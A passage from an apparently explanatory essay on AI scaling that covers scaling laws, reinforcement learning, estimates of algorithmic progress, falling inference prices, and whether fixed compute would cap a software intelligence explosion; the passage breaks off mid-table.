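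Thompson and colleagues also explain why flexible learners need so much data and computation. In a simulation, ten of a thousand possible factors influenced the result. A model given only those ten needed 15 observations to reach a certain accuracy, while a model that had to consider all thousand needed 1,500. Penalising unnecessary factors, which Thompson and colleagues compare to what training does in a neural network, reduced this to 175, but the computer still had to process all thousand factors. Prior knowledge can therefore replace both data and computation. However, a model built on incomplete knowledge stops improving, and the flexible model eventually overtakes it.

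Their forecasts have held up less well than their analysis. They estimated that cutting the ImageNet error from 11.5% to 5% would take 100,000 times the compute and cost about $100 billion. A different formula, which fits the past data about equally well, gives a cost of 10¹⁹ dollars, a hundred million times as much, so neither formula is much use for prediction. The paper also warned that compute would soon become a limit for many applications. Five years later, Grok 4's estimated training compute was about 5,000 times the figure they gave for the best image classifier when they wrote.

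### From loss to capability

Fogelson and colleagues describe a simple link between loss and test scores. If R is the reducible loss per token and a correct answer takes T tokens, the probability of getting all of them right is about

e^(−R × T)

Suppose R × T is 2, so the model answers 14% of questions correctly. With b at 0.15, a thousand times the compute lowers R × T to 0.69 and raises accuracy to 50%. Multiplying compute by a thousand again raises accuracy to 79%, and a third time to 92%. Loss falls by the same proportion each time, while the score rises quickly and then levels off. The formula assumes that errors on different tokens are independent, that the model can't correct a mistake and that only one wording counts as right, so it can't predict the score on a real test. But it explains why benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

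The Epoch Capabilities Index removes this levelling-off by combining easy and hard benchmarks. According to Fogelson and colleagues, the capability scores behind it rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. The agreement isn't built in, since Ho and colleagues fitted the scores without using compute or release dates. They found that the score of the best model rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 0.67. Their conversion from capability C to time horizon is

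time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

so 0.55 units multiply the time horizon by 7.6, a doubling about every four months. If C rises with the logarithm of compute, the time horizon must rise as a power of compute. Fogelson and colleagues report other research that finds such a power law, though some of its time horizons are estimates from benchmark scores.

They also give a mechanism for it. If every step of a task fails with probability ε, independently of the others, the number of steps a model can complete with probability q is

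n = log q / log(1 − ε)

With q at 50%, an error rate of 1% allows 69 steps and an error rate of 0.5% allows 138, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon.

If the error rate per step fell only as fast as the reducible loss, a 7.6-fold increase in one year would require about 500,000 times the compute with b at 0.15, and over 3,000 times with b at 0.25. Even in the rapid expansion of 2012 to 2019, compute grew only tenfold a year. So either the errors that matter in long tasks fall much faster than the loss, perhaps because models learn to notice and repair mistakes, or most of the increase came from something other than larger training runs.

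Whether more compute still seems worthwhile also depends on how performance is measured. Fogelson and colleagues prove that if two developers both benefit from better chips and algorithms, but only one also spends more every year, the gap between them eventually disappears on any measure with an upper limit, such as a percentage score. On a measure without a limit, such as the time horizon, the gap can last or keep growing. A programmer who checks an AI system's work every few hours would eventually stop noticing the difference, but one who wants to hand over the longest possible task would still notice it.

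### Reinforcement learning

The scaling laws for loss describe pretraining, in which a model learns to predict existing text. Companies now follow pretraining with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted one law to both stages in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They used chess because experiments with full-size language models would have cost too much.

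They trained language models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the moves in human games. The models then learned to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and finally practised on chess puzzles by reinforcement learning. A model earned a reward only if every move of its solution was right. The researchers ran this last stage from 36 combinations of model size and amount of pretraining, and described the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt as

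share solved = f(pretraining loss) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − 20)

N is the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens and C_RL the compute spent on reinforcement learning. f is the share when C_RL is 10²⁰ FLOP, and g is the amount added by each tenfold increase in C_RL.

Models with lower pretraining loss performed better at any given amount of reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of 0.99 at the highest amount. Pretraining on more tokens also made models improve faster during reinforcement learning. When the total compute budget was small, it was best to use nearly all of it for pretraining. As the budget for the 20-million-parameter model grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32%.

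Reinforcement learning had much less effect on how often the model found the solution at least once in 16 attempts, and almost none for larger models. On easy puzzles, it mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised the probability of correct moves that had started below 5%, but it also made some models more confident in wrong moves.

These runs used about a millionth of the compute of a frontier model. The straight line in the formula also only approximates the middle of an S-curve, and it failed on puzzles that the stronger models had nearly mastered. As a check outside chess, Shen and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematical text and started reinforcement learning from 14 points between 10 and 200 billion tokens of pretraining. Longer pretraining again led to better results and faster improvement.

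### Computation while the model runs

Inference compute can partly replace training compute. AlphaZero looks ahead through possible moves before each turn, and Jones varied how many positions it examined. On the 9 × 9 board, training with ten times the compute reduced the computation needed to play at the same strength by a factor of about 15. The extra training adds nine times the original training compute and saves 14/15 of the computation during play, so it reduces the total once play would otherwise use more than roughly ten times the original training compute. A company with many users has reason to train more, while someone who needs only a few answers may do better with a model trained with less compute and more computation per answer.

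A language model can also attempt the same problem many times. Fogelson and colleagues give a formula that often fits the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts:

share solved = e^(a × k^b)

where a and b are negative constants, this b being unrelated to the exponent for loss. For a model that solves 20% of problems at the first attempt, and with b at −0.3, the formula gives 45% for 10 attempts, 67% for 100 and 82% for 1,000. The user gets this benefit only if something can pick out the right answer, as a test can for a computer program. Nor does the total amount of inference compute determine the result, since many short chains of thought can't always replace a long one.

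Returns diminish here too. Playing strength in Hex levels off as the program searches further ahead, and Fogelson and colleagues cite evidence of sharply diminishing returns on METR's tasks. They leave a single law covering both training and inference compute to future work.

### Whether compute caused the gains

Controlled experiments settle whether more compute improves performance at small scale. When Jones or the researchers behind a scaling law change the compute and leave the algorithm alone, the improvement must come from the compute and any extra data it processes. The record of frontier models is much weaker evidence, because compute, data, algorithms and chip design all improved over the same years, so any of them would correlate with capability. Causation can also run the other way, since companies spend the most on methods that already look promising in small tests.

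Thompson and colleagues found that computing power explains 88% of the variation in the ratings of chess programs, and they attribute only the remaining 12% to everything else. But if programmers steadily found better methods while machines got faster, the 88% would include some of the improvement from those methods, so it doesn't measure how much compute contributed. The researchers justify their causal reading with evidence from outside the regression. Weather forecasters, for example, test whether a calculation that must normally finish in one hour gives a better forecast if it runs for two. For chess, the team behind Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov, had estimated a gain of 200 rating points per tenfold increase in speed, not far below the 242 in the historical data.

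GPT-5 is more capable than its predecessor GPT-4.5, although it was probably trained with less compute. OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of either model. Ho and colleagues give GPT-5 a capability score of 2.65 and GPT-4.5 a score of 2.09, a gap as large as a typical year of progress. The small model o1-mini, which OpenAI released before GPT-4.5, also scores higher than GPT-4.5, at 2.16. Both o1-mini and GPT-5 write out a chain of thought, which uses more inference compute per answer, and they were trained with reinforcement learning to make use of that extra compute. A large gain in capability therefore doesn't always require a larger training run, though GPT-5 might still have benefited from one.

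No public estimates of training compute seem to exist for the leading closed models of 2026, so people outside the companies can't tell whether the relation between compute and the capability index still holds at the frontier.

### When data run out

More compute lowers the loss efficiently only if the amount of data grows too. If both exponents in the loss formula are 0.5, close to the fit by Kumar and colleagues, then at the best split of compute between model size and data, half of the reducible loss comes from the limited number of parameters and half from the limited data. Without more data, extra compute can go only into a larger model, which reduces only the half due to limited parameters.

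| Extra training compute | Reducible loss removed if data grow too | If the data stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 44% | 34% |
| 100 times | 68% | 45% |
| 1,000 times | 82% | 48% |
| 10,000 times | 90% | 49.5% |

With fixed data, the elasticity of the reducible loss with respect to compute falls from 0.25 at the start to 0.015 after a thousandfold increase in compute. Data would then be a bottleneck in the strict sense, and faster machines would hardly help.

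Larger training runs need more text as well as more chips, and companies can buy only text that has already been written. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 18 trillion tokens. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which Epoch AI considered feasible by 2030, needs about 820 trillion, or 82 times as many as NVIDIA used to train its 4-bit model.

Shen and colleagues' results give some further support to the view that data matter more. In their fit of how fast a model improves in reinforcement learning, pretraining tokens had a larger weight than parameters. The weights would be equal if only total pretraining compute mattered, because compute is proportional to parameters times tokens. The evidence comes from a few dozen small chess models, and the mathematics check can't confirm it because all its checkpoints had the same number of parameters.

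Compute can also produce data. Cireşan and colleagues turned 60,000 images into a practically endless supply by distorting them, and AlphaZero generates all its own games. Language models can practise on any number of mathematics or programming problems if a program can check the answers. But a model that starts from random weights would almost never earn a reward on such problems, so it first has to learn from human text. In the chess experiments, starting reinforcement learning before the models were well pretrained brought only limited gains. A shortage of data is therefore most likely to limit learning in subjects where no program can check an answer, such as judging whether an essay is persuasive, because compute can't easily make up for missing examples in those subjects.

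## Separating better algorithms from more computation

In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a small network to read handwritten digits from postal codes. It was probably the first practical use of a network trained from end to end with back-propagation. Chameleon's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023), a set of teaching notebooks on the experiment, notes that people had tuned some of the weights in earlier networks by hand. In 2022, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the 1989 network to see how much methods developed in the 33 years since would improve it. The original, with 9,760 weights, took three days to train on a workstation. Karpathy's laptop took 90 seconds, about 3,000 times faster.

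The 1989 images seem to be lost, so Karpathy shrank MNIST digits to the same size and used the same numbers for training (7,291) and testing (2,007). He then added later methods one after another.

| Version of the network | Errors on 2,007 test images |
|---|---|
| 1989 design | 82 |
| + a loss function meant for classification | 87 |
| + AdamW, a modern optimizer | 72 |
| + training images shifted by up to one pixel | 43 |
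| + dropout (randomly switching off units) and a simpler activation function | 32 |
| 1989 design, 50,000 training images | 54 |
| All later methods, 50,000 training images | 24 |

The later methods removed 61% of the errors without using more images or making the finished network slower, though training took nearly four times as long. Karpathy found that longer training alone hardly helped the old design. Training on seven times as many images without the new methods removed 34% of the errors, in a run that processed about 30 times as many examples as the original.

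After that, he ran out of easy improvements. Many other inventions of those 33 years mostly help to stabilise much larger networks, and a tiny version of a modern image transformer did worse than the old design. He expected further progress to require a larger network and therefore a more powerful computer. Better algorithms achieved a lot with little computation, but some were useful only with more.

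The experiment also shows that measuring algorithms by the compute they save works only if both methods can reach the same target. If extra training never brings the old design down to 32 errors, we can't calculate how much compute the new methods save at that target.

### Compute saved at a fixed level of performance

If reaching a given loss once took 100 units of training compute and now takes 10, algorithmic efficiency has risen tenfold. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to a reference year, so a tenfold increase in each raises effective compute a hundredfold.

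In 2024, Epoch AI estimated the rate of improvement from 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. The regression relates each model's loss to its date and scale. In its simplest form, the idea is a scaling law in which the same compute C counts for more every year:

loss − E = k × (C × gᵗ)^(−b)

Here t is the number of years since the reference date and g is the yearly gain in efficiency. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given loss halves about every eight months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the estimate as 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. A halving time of h months means that efficiency grows by a factor of 2^(12/h) each year, so 8.4 months gives a yearly factor of 2.7, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. A similar regression on image classifiers, which Tadepalli also cites, gives a halving time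 of nine months, or a yearly factor of 2.5.

As with the chess ratings, the method's main weakness is that compute and algorithms improved together. Suppose the compute of leading models grows fourfold every year while their reducible loss falls by 29%. If b is 0.15, that fall corresponds to a tenfold rise in effective compute, which leaves a factor of 2.5 for algorithms. That factor would be 4.4 if b were 0.12, and only 1.4 if b were 0.20. A regression can separate the two influences only because some models used unusually large or small amounts of compute for their date.

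Epoch AI acknowledges this problem. It also tested dozens of formulas and found that many different rates are compatible with the data. According to a later argument by Parker Whitfill, an economist at METR, correcting for the link between scale and measured efficiency may reduce the total gain over the period by a factor of about ten. If the total was 22,000 times over eleven years, as the regression implies, that correction would lower the yearly rate from 2.5 to 2.0. (The regression's own rate of 2.7 would produce 22,000 times in about ten years.)

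Epoch AI also attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance to more compute and data, and 5% to 40% to new algorithms. It found that the share due to algorithms had fallen since companies began to scale up faster around 2018. The transformer accounted for almost two years' worth of algorithmic progress, roughly a factor of seven at the estimated rate.

### Retraining old designs

A controlled experiment can avoid confusing the effect of compute with that of date. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, reverted one component at a time to an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. They tested activation functions, methods of encoding word positions, normalisation (rescaling the signals inside the network), learning-rate schedules and optimizers. Most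 of the newer versions reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from an LSTM to a transformer, gives 21.7, but a model with all of the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. Two improvements can fix the same weakness, in which case the second adds less. Multiplying published gains together therefore tends to overestimate total progress.

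Some innovations were hard to test at this scale, so the researchers took estimates of their gains from other work: about 2 times for sending each token to only a few specialised subnetworks, up to 3 times for better data and about 1.6 times for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9 gives a gain of roughly 76 times. The regression implied 22,000 times, so a factor of about 290 remains unexplained.

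### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues' proposed explanation is that the two largest improvements save more compute when more compute is used. They trained LSTMs with up to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with up to 29 million, and compared how quickly their reducible loss fell. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. The researchers estimate that the factor was 77 at 2017 compute levels.

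This pattern appears whenever two designs follow scaling laws with different exponents. If the old design's reducible loss falls as C^(−b_old) and the new one's as C^(−b_new), then a new model trained with compute T matches an old one trained with G × T, where

G = constant × T^(b_new/b_old − 1)

Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.093 for the transformer. If the LSTM's exponent were 0.07, the transformer's advantage would grow as compute to the power of 0.33, and a thousand times the compute would make it about ten times larger. When they removed the post-2017 improvements from the transformer, its exponent hardly changed, so those improvements save about the same fraction of compute at every size they tested.

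The second gain that grows with scale came from correcting how engineers divide compute between model size and data. In 2020, researchers led by Jared Kaplan at OpenAI recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. The 2022 Chinchilla paper found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. The two rules give similar results at the scale of Kaplan's experiments but diverge above it, so models that followed Kaplan's rule became increasingly oversized as compute grew.

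A rough calculation shows the cost of such a mistake. If both exponents in the loss formula are 0.5 and a model has x times too many parameters, and x times too little data, the compute it needs rises by a factor of

((√x + 1/√x) / 2)⁴

For a model 5.5 times too large, this factor is 3.7, which happens to equal the researchers' estimate of what the correction saved at 2023 compute levels. They concede that nobody knows which rule many developers followed, so the correction may have saved less in practice.

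The next table shows their reconstruction of progress from 2012 to 2023 for a model trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything that doesn't depend on scale | 2.6 | 12% |
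| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

A 3,360-fold gain over eleven years averages 2.1-fold a year, which is reasonably close to the regression's estimate. The part of the gain that doesn't depend on scale comes to only 9% a year. The researchers estimate that for someone with 10¹⁶ FLOP of computation, algorithms may have improved only 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold improvement they would expect from hardware in that time under Moore's law.

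The 352 depends heavily on the fitted exponents, because the fits start at 10¹⁶ FLOP and the table describes models with more than a million times as much. Over that range, an LSTM exponent of 0.07 would multiply the transformer's advantage by 94, and an exponent of 0.065 would multiply it by 384. Tadepalli quotes a total of 6,930 for the same reconstruction, about twice the current figure and apparently from an earlier version of the paper. The size of the gain is therefore uncertain, but the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of it when the researchers varied the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction.

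The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs, because researchers spent years learning how best to scale transformers and hardly anyone did the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues found that a one-layer network beat a two-layer one at the smallest and largest sizes they tried, but they couldn't repeat a full search for good settings at every scale, so better settings could narrow the gap.

If gains do grow with scale, the rate of algorithmic progress depends on the old algorithm used for comparison. A company could train ever larger transformers with specialised subnetworks without changing the design. Its efficiency relative to an LSTM would rise by about 63% a year, because LSTMs do worse and worse at the larger scales. But it would always be twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so by that comparison its rate of progress would be zero. In the regression over historical models,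 this company would look the same as one whose researchers find something new every year.

### Falling prices

Another measure is the price of reaching a given score on a benchmark. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a test by the lowest price per token that any provider charged. Counting tokens matters because a reasoning model can have cheaper tokens and still cost more per answer if it uses more of them. They then fitted the logarithm of the total price to the score and the date, using models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

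Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year. Competition explains some of the fall, since a company can cut its profit margin without improving anything. The researchers therefore looked separately at models with published weights, which any provider can run, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. That left a fall of about a factor of 3 per year. Tadepalli puts this estimate at 3.2, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8.

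The result describes inference, so the rate for training may differ. The rate also varied greatly with the score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the price of performance in the highest range fell by a factor of 31 a year, and in the lowest by a factor of only 1.7. The data for programming tasks consisted of 21 prices from 19 models, too few to rule out that prices at a fixed score hadn't changed.

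Much of the saving may depend on computation already used to train larger models. In distillation, engineers train a small model on the answers of a larger one, which can make it much better than training on ordinary text would. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that distillation explains most of the fall in inference cost. If he is right, small models improve because larger ones do, and prices would fall more slowly once companies stopped training larger models, even if engineers still knew how to distil.

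### Fits to capability scores

Loss and single benchmarks each have gaps that a combined capability score can partly fill. Ho and colleagues used the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate training efficiency. They assumed that a model's capability rises with the logarithm of its training compute F:

capability = k × log F + q

The slope k measures how much capability rises with compute, and q measures the quality of the algorithms and data. k was estimated by comparing models of different sizes within the same family, to avoid counting gains from better algorithms. Only three families had enough data, all from Meta and with four models each. Their average slope was 0.168. Among leading models, q rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

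| Family used for the slope | k | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5 times |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4 times |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times |

The slope is in an exponent, so three similar-looking slopes give very different answers, ranging from 1 to 50 with their error margins included. Ho and colleagues distrust the result for Llama 3.1 but found no good reason to leave it out. Their central estimate rose to 9 times a year when they followed the models with the best algorithms for their date instead of the most capable ones. They also assumed that k is constant, which excludes the kind of scale dependence that the LSTM experiments suggest.

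The central estimates are consistent with reported growth in compute. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, of which algorithms account for 0.297. At a slope of 0.168, the remaining 0.253 requires compute to grow about 4.5-fold a year, and Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of 4- to 5-fold a year since 2010.

### Catching up

The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by MIRI, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. For each of several levels of capability, the analysis picks out every model that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model, and draws a line through them. It uses Epoch AI's compute estimates and the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, for 2023 to 2025.

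The median slope was 16 times a year. An average that weights the levels by the analyst's judgement was about 60 times a year, which means the compute needed halves every two months. The analyst forecast 20 times for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

A few inefficient models can produce such a result. Suppose the first model to reach a certain level used five times as much compute as the best methods of its day required. A year later, the best methods need only a third as much compute as before, and a more careful company uses them to reach the same level. The line then shows a 15-fold gain, though the methods improved only threefold. Companies at the frontier have good reasons to use compute inefficiently, since they're trying to reach a level first. The effect would fade over a long series, but this one covers only about two years.

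Part of the gain still counts when estimating how soon a small company can reproduce today's best model, but it is much less useful for predicting how fast the best model will improve. Companies that are catching up may use data from stronger models, and their training totals don't include the compute that produced those data. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate because this extra compute could distort the relationship between training compute and capability.

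### Records for cheap and fast training

Direct records of training cost require less statistical estimation. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's chips for a week, at a cost of about $43,000. Karpathy's program nanochat can now train a model in three hours, for $73, that matches GPT-2's score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. The cost has fallen by a factor of about 600 in seven years, halving every nine months. Part of that drop comes from cheaper hardware, so it doesn't confirm the regression's result, even though the two look consistent.

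Byrnes offers a rough guess at how the 600 might divide up.

| Possible source | Factor over seven years | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 1.29 |
| Better training data | 8 | 1.35 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 1.26 |
| Better use of the machine | 2.5 | 1.14 |
| Everything except hardware | 100 | 1.93 |

On this guess, progress is 26% a year if we count only the learning algorithm, and 93% if we also count data and better use of the machine. Cunningham and colleagues report much faster progress toward roughly the same target. They find that algorithmic progress reduced the training needed to reach GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or 2.55 times a year. The two figures use different tests of success, but a sevenfold disagreement over the whole period, about a model that anyone can now train for $73, shows how far researchers are from agreeing on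 how to measure algorithmic progress.

Speed contests can also reward software improvements that leave the learning algorithm unchanged. In the nanoGPT speedrun, programmers compete to train a small GPT-2 model to a fixed loss in the shortest time. In 2024, the record time fell by 9% because they installed a newer version of PyTorch. Such tuning can reduce costs substantially, and the first version of flash attention made some training runs three times faster. But these gains are limited, because no program can exceed the chip's peak rate and no weight can have less than one bit.

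Tuning of this kind can also lead to double counting. Byrnes uses this to explain a well-known estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who guessed in 2025 that algorithms were improving about fourfold a year. Over seven years that would be a factor of about 16,000, and Byrnes finds even 3,000 implausible. For example, a company might use 60% of its chips' peak speed, drop to 40% after buying more chips because of communication delays, and then get back to 60% through clever programming. Its engineers might record a gain of 1.5 times, but multiplying that by the growth in chips counts the same operations twice.

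Lower precision can also lead to double counting. If a new chip supports narrower numbers and engineers find a way to train with them, the saving may be counted once as faster hardware and again as a better algorithm.

Byrnes estimates that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, improvements to the learning algorithm have raised efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He relies heavily on the retraining experiments, so his estimate isn't independent evidence, and he says he has never trained a language model. The estimate excludes methods that let models handle much longer texts, because he found no good way to express their value as efficiency.

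### Why the estimates differ

| Method | Period | What stays fixed | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining, changes that don't depend on scale | 2012–2023 | Pretraining loss | 1.09 times |
| Retraining, extrapolated to large models | 2012–2023 | Pretraining loss | 2.1 times |
| Regression over 231 models | 2012–2023 | Pretraining loss | 2.7 times |
| Inference prices without hardware or competition | 2024–2025 | Benchmark score | 3 times |
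| Fit to capability scores | to 2025 | Combined score | 6 times |
| Lines through the cheapest models so far | 2023–2025 | Combined score | 16 to 60 times |

Cunningham and colleagues list two further estimates that cover the whole system, including what companies do after pretraining. In 2025, Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker estimated a factor of 3.5 a year, and in 2026, Anson Ho estimated a factor of 10 a year.

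The estimates for whole systems are higher partly because pretraining loss doesn't capture much of what companies improved after 2023. A chain of thought, for example, can raise test scores without changing how well the underlying model predicts ordinary text. Ho and a colleague estimated in 2025 that the shift to reasoning models was worth about ten times the pretraining compute, though each answer takes more compute to produce. A tenfold gain multiplies the estimated yearly rate of improvement by 3.2 if the estimate covers two years, but by only 1.2 if it covers eleven.

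Data quality has a similar effect. Losses on different collections of text are hard to compare, so an estimate based on loss may miss the gain from replacing random web pages with carefully chosen teaching material. Benchmark scores do reflect such data, and companies wouldn't spend billions on expert-written examples if they made no difference. In one large comparison that Gundlach and colleagues cite, most older web collections were within a factor of three of one another, while the designers of a newer one claimed a tenfold gain.

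The rate of decline also depends on which level of performance is the target. Imitation, tuning and distillation make a fixed level cheaper to reach, but none of these necessarily helps a company go beyond the best existing model. The steepest declines, such as the 31-fold fall in inference prices, are for levels that models had reached only recently, while older levels had already gone through their steepest decline.

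Finally, the lack of public compute figures for recent models can distort estimated rates of algorithmic progress. If an analyst overestimates the compute of the last model in a two-year series by a factor of four, the estimated yearly gain is too low by a factor of two. Estimates that include reasoning models depend on the years with the worst compute data.

The estimates together make it quite likely that frontier pretraining became two to three times more efficient each year up to 2023. A gain of 3 to 10 times a year seems plausible for whole systems since then. Rates of 16 times a year or more describe how quickly other developers can catch up with the frontier. None of these figures measures how much of the gain would have happened if compute had not grown.

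### If compute stops growing

The usual model assumes that capability depends only on A × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. A tenfold increase in either therefore has the same effect, and gains in one never make the other useless. Cunningham and colleagues use this model but note that it would fail if the gains from better algorithms depended on scale.

If capability also rises with the logarithm of A × T, the share of its growth that comes from algorithms is

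log g_A / (log g_A + log g_T)

where g_A and g_T are the yearly factors. With compute growing 4.5 times a year, algorithms that improve 2.1 times a year account for 33% of the growth, 3.5 times a year for 45% and 10 times a year for 60%. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker attribute 46% of the growth in METR's time horizon to algorithmic progress, which fits their own estimate of 3.5. The capability scores point to a similar share, since 0.297 of 0.55 units a year is 54%. This agreement is weaker than it looks, because both calculations treat the effects of compute and algorithms as separable.

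Under this model, capability would keep improving more slowly if compute stopped growing. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, according to the METR figures Tadepalli uses. With a software share of 46%, it would double every 285 days on constant compute if researchers kept finding improvements at the same pace. Ho and colleagues similarly calculate that capability would still rise by about 0.3 units a year.

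At the opposite extreme, capability depends on the smaller of A and T, measured in comparable units. A better algorithm then brings no benefit unless the machine is large enough, and vice versa. If T is the smaller when compute stops growing, capability stops rising immediately, even if algorithms keep improving. If A is instead half of T at that point and grows by a factor of 3.5 a year, capability keeps rising for about seven months, until A reaches T, and then stops.

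| | A × T | Smaller of A and T |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithm, same compute | Always helps | Helps only if A is the smaller |
| More compute, same algorithm | Always helps | Helps only if T is the smaller |
| Compute stops growing | Slower progress | Progress stops, at once or after a delay |

The experiments contradict the second model in its pure form. Karpathy's later methods helped a tiny network, and the transformer beat the LSTM on small compute budgets. More compute also improves models when the algorithm stays the same. If a better algorithm and more compute each help from the same starting point, neither A nor T can be the only limit there. The A × T model is also wrong if an algorithm's benefit changes with the size of the training run, as the retraining experiments suggest.

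An intermediate model lets efficiency itself grow with compute:

A = a × T^s

The factor a rises when someone finds a better algorithm, while T^s rises whenever companies train larger models. If s is 0.33, roughly what the LSTM comparison suggests, and compute grows by a factor of 4.5 each year, measured efficiency rises by 64% a year even if a never changes. That increase stops as soon as compute stops growing, though models already trained keep their advantage.

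If measured efficiency grows by a factor of 2.7 a year and a factor of 1.64 comes from scale in this way, new ideas contribute the remaining factor of about 1.65. If compute stayed constant, effective compute would then grow by 65% a year instead of the 170% that the A × T model predicts, and capability would improve at a fifth of its former rate instead of two fifths. A new architecture could still bring a large jump at the existing scale, as the transformer did even in small experiments. Nobody can estimate how often such jumps happen because they are so rare, with only one of that size in pretraining since 2017.

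## Judging whether computing power limits the search for better algorithms

If companies stopped adding chips, capability could keep rising as long as researchers found better algorithms, but finding them takes compute too. Researchers can rarely tell from theory whether a new optimizer or network design will lower the loss, so they train models with and without it and compare the results. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest to experiments, meaning training that didn't directly shape the weights of a released product. Cunningham and colleagues, who cite the estimate, mention similar proportions at Chinese companies and for the OLMo 3 family of models.

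The split shows that companies think experiments are worth paying for, but not how much slower progress would be without them. To estimate that, economists ask what would happen if research labour became almost unlimited while compute stayed the same. The question is becoming practical because AI systems now do part of the research. If they found better algorithms that let the same chips run more AI researchers, progress might keep accelerating without new hardware, a scenario called a software intelligence explosion.

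### Unlimited labour and fixed compute

A standard formula for how two inputs combine is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is research output (how fast algorithms improve), K is compute, and L is research labour, human or AI. The weight α sets how much compute matters relative to labour, and ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. Economists also express ρ as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). Compute and labour are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if σ is below 1, in which case a shortage of one makes the other less useful.

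Suppose K = 1, the weights are equal and ρ = −0.2. With L = 1, output is 1. As labour grows, L^(−0.2) shrinks towards zero and leaves only the compute term, so output approaches 0.5^(−5) = 32. Adding labour alone can therefore never make the company's research more than 32 times as fast as it was at the start.

| Labour multiplied by | Output, ρ = −0.4 | Output, ρ = −0.2 | Output, ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
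| 10 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | Unlimited |

Tom Davidson works through this case in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Estimates of ρ from other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100. Researchers at Epoch AI had cited a study of American manufacturing that estimated σ at 0.7, or ρ at about −0.4. They argued that at that value an explosion would stop before efficiency had improved tenfold.

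The ceiling limits how fast algorithms improve, not how good they can eventually become. At 32 times the normal speed, a decade of progress would take less than four months. But ideas get harder to find, so progress slows again once research output stops growing.

The ceiling, α^(1/ρ), depends heavily on α, which Davidson treats as less important than ρ. Tadepalli cites an estimate that compute makes up about two thirds of research spending. If α is two thirds instead of one half, and ρ = −0.2, the ceiling drops from 32 to 7.6.

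### What four companies bought

None of those estimates of ρ comes from AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each company chooses the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research it wants to do. The CES formula then gives

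log(K/L) = σ × log(wage / price of compute) + constant

If the price of compute halves relative to wages, a company uses six times as much compute per employee when σ is 2.58 and the same amount when σ is 0.

Whitfill and Wu combined headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and estimates of training compute into 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They then fitted two versions of the formula. The first combines labour with the total compute used for research. The second replaces total research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, which is research compute divided by the compute of the company's training runs. They included the second version because a test on a small model may reveal little about a large one, in which case experiments have to grow with the models.

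| What labour combines with | Estimated σ | Standard error | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
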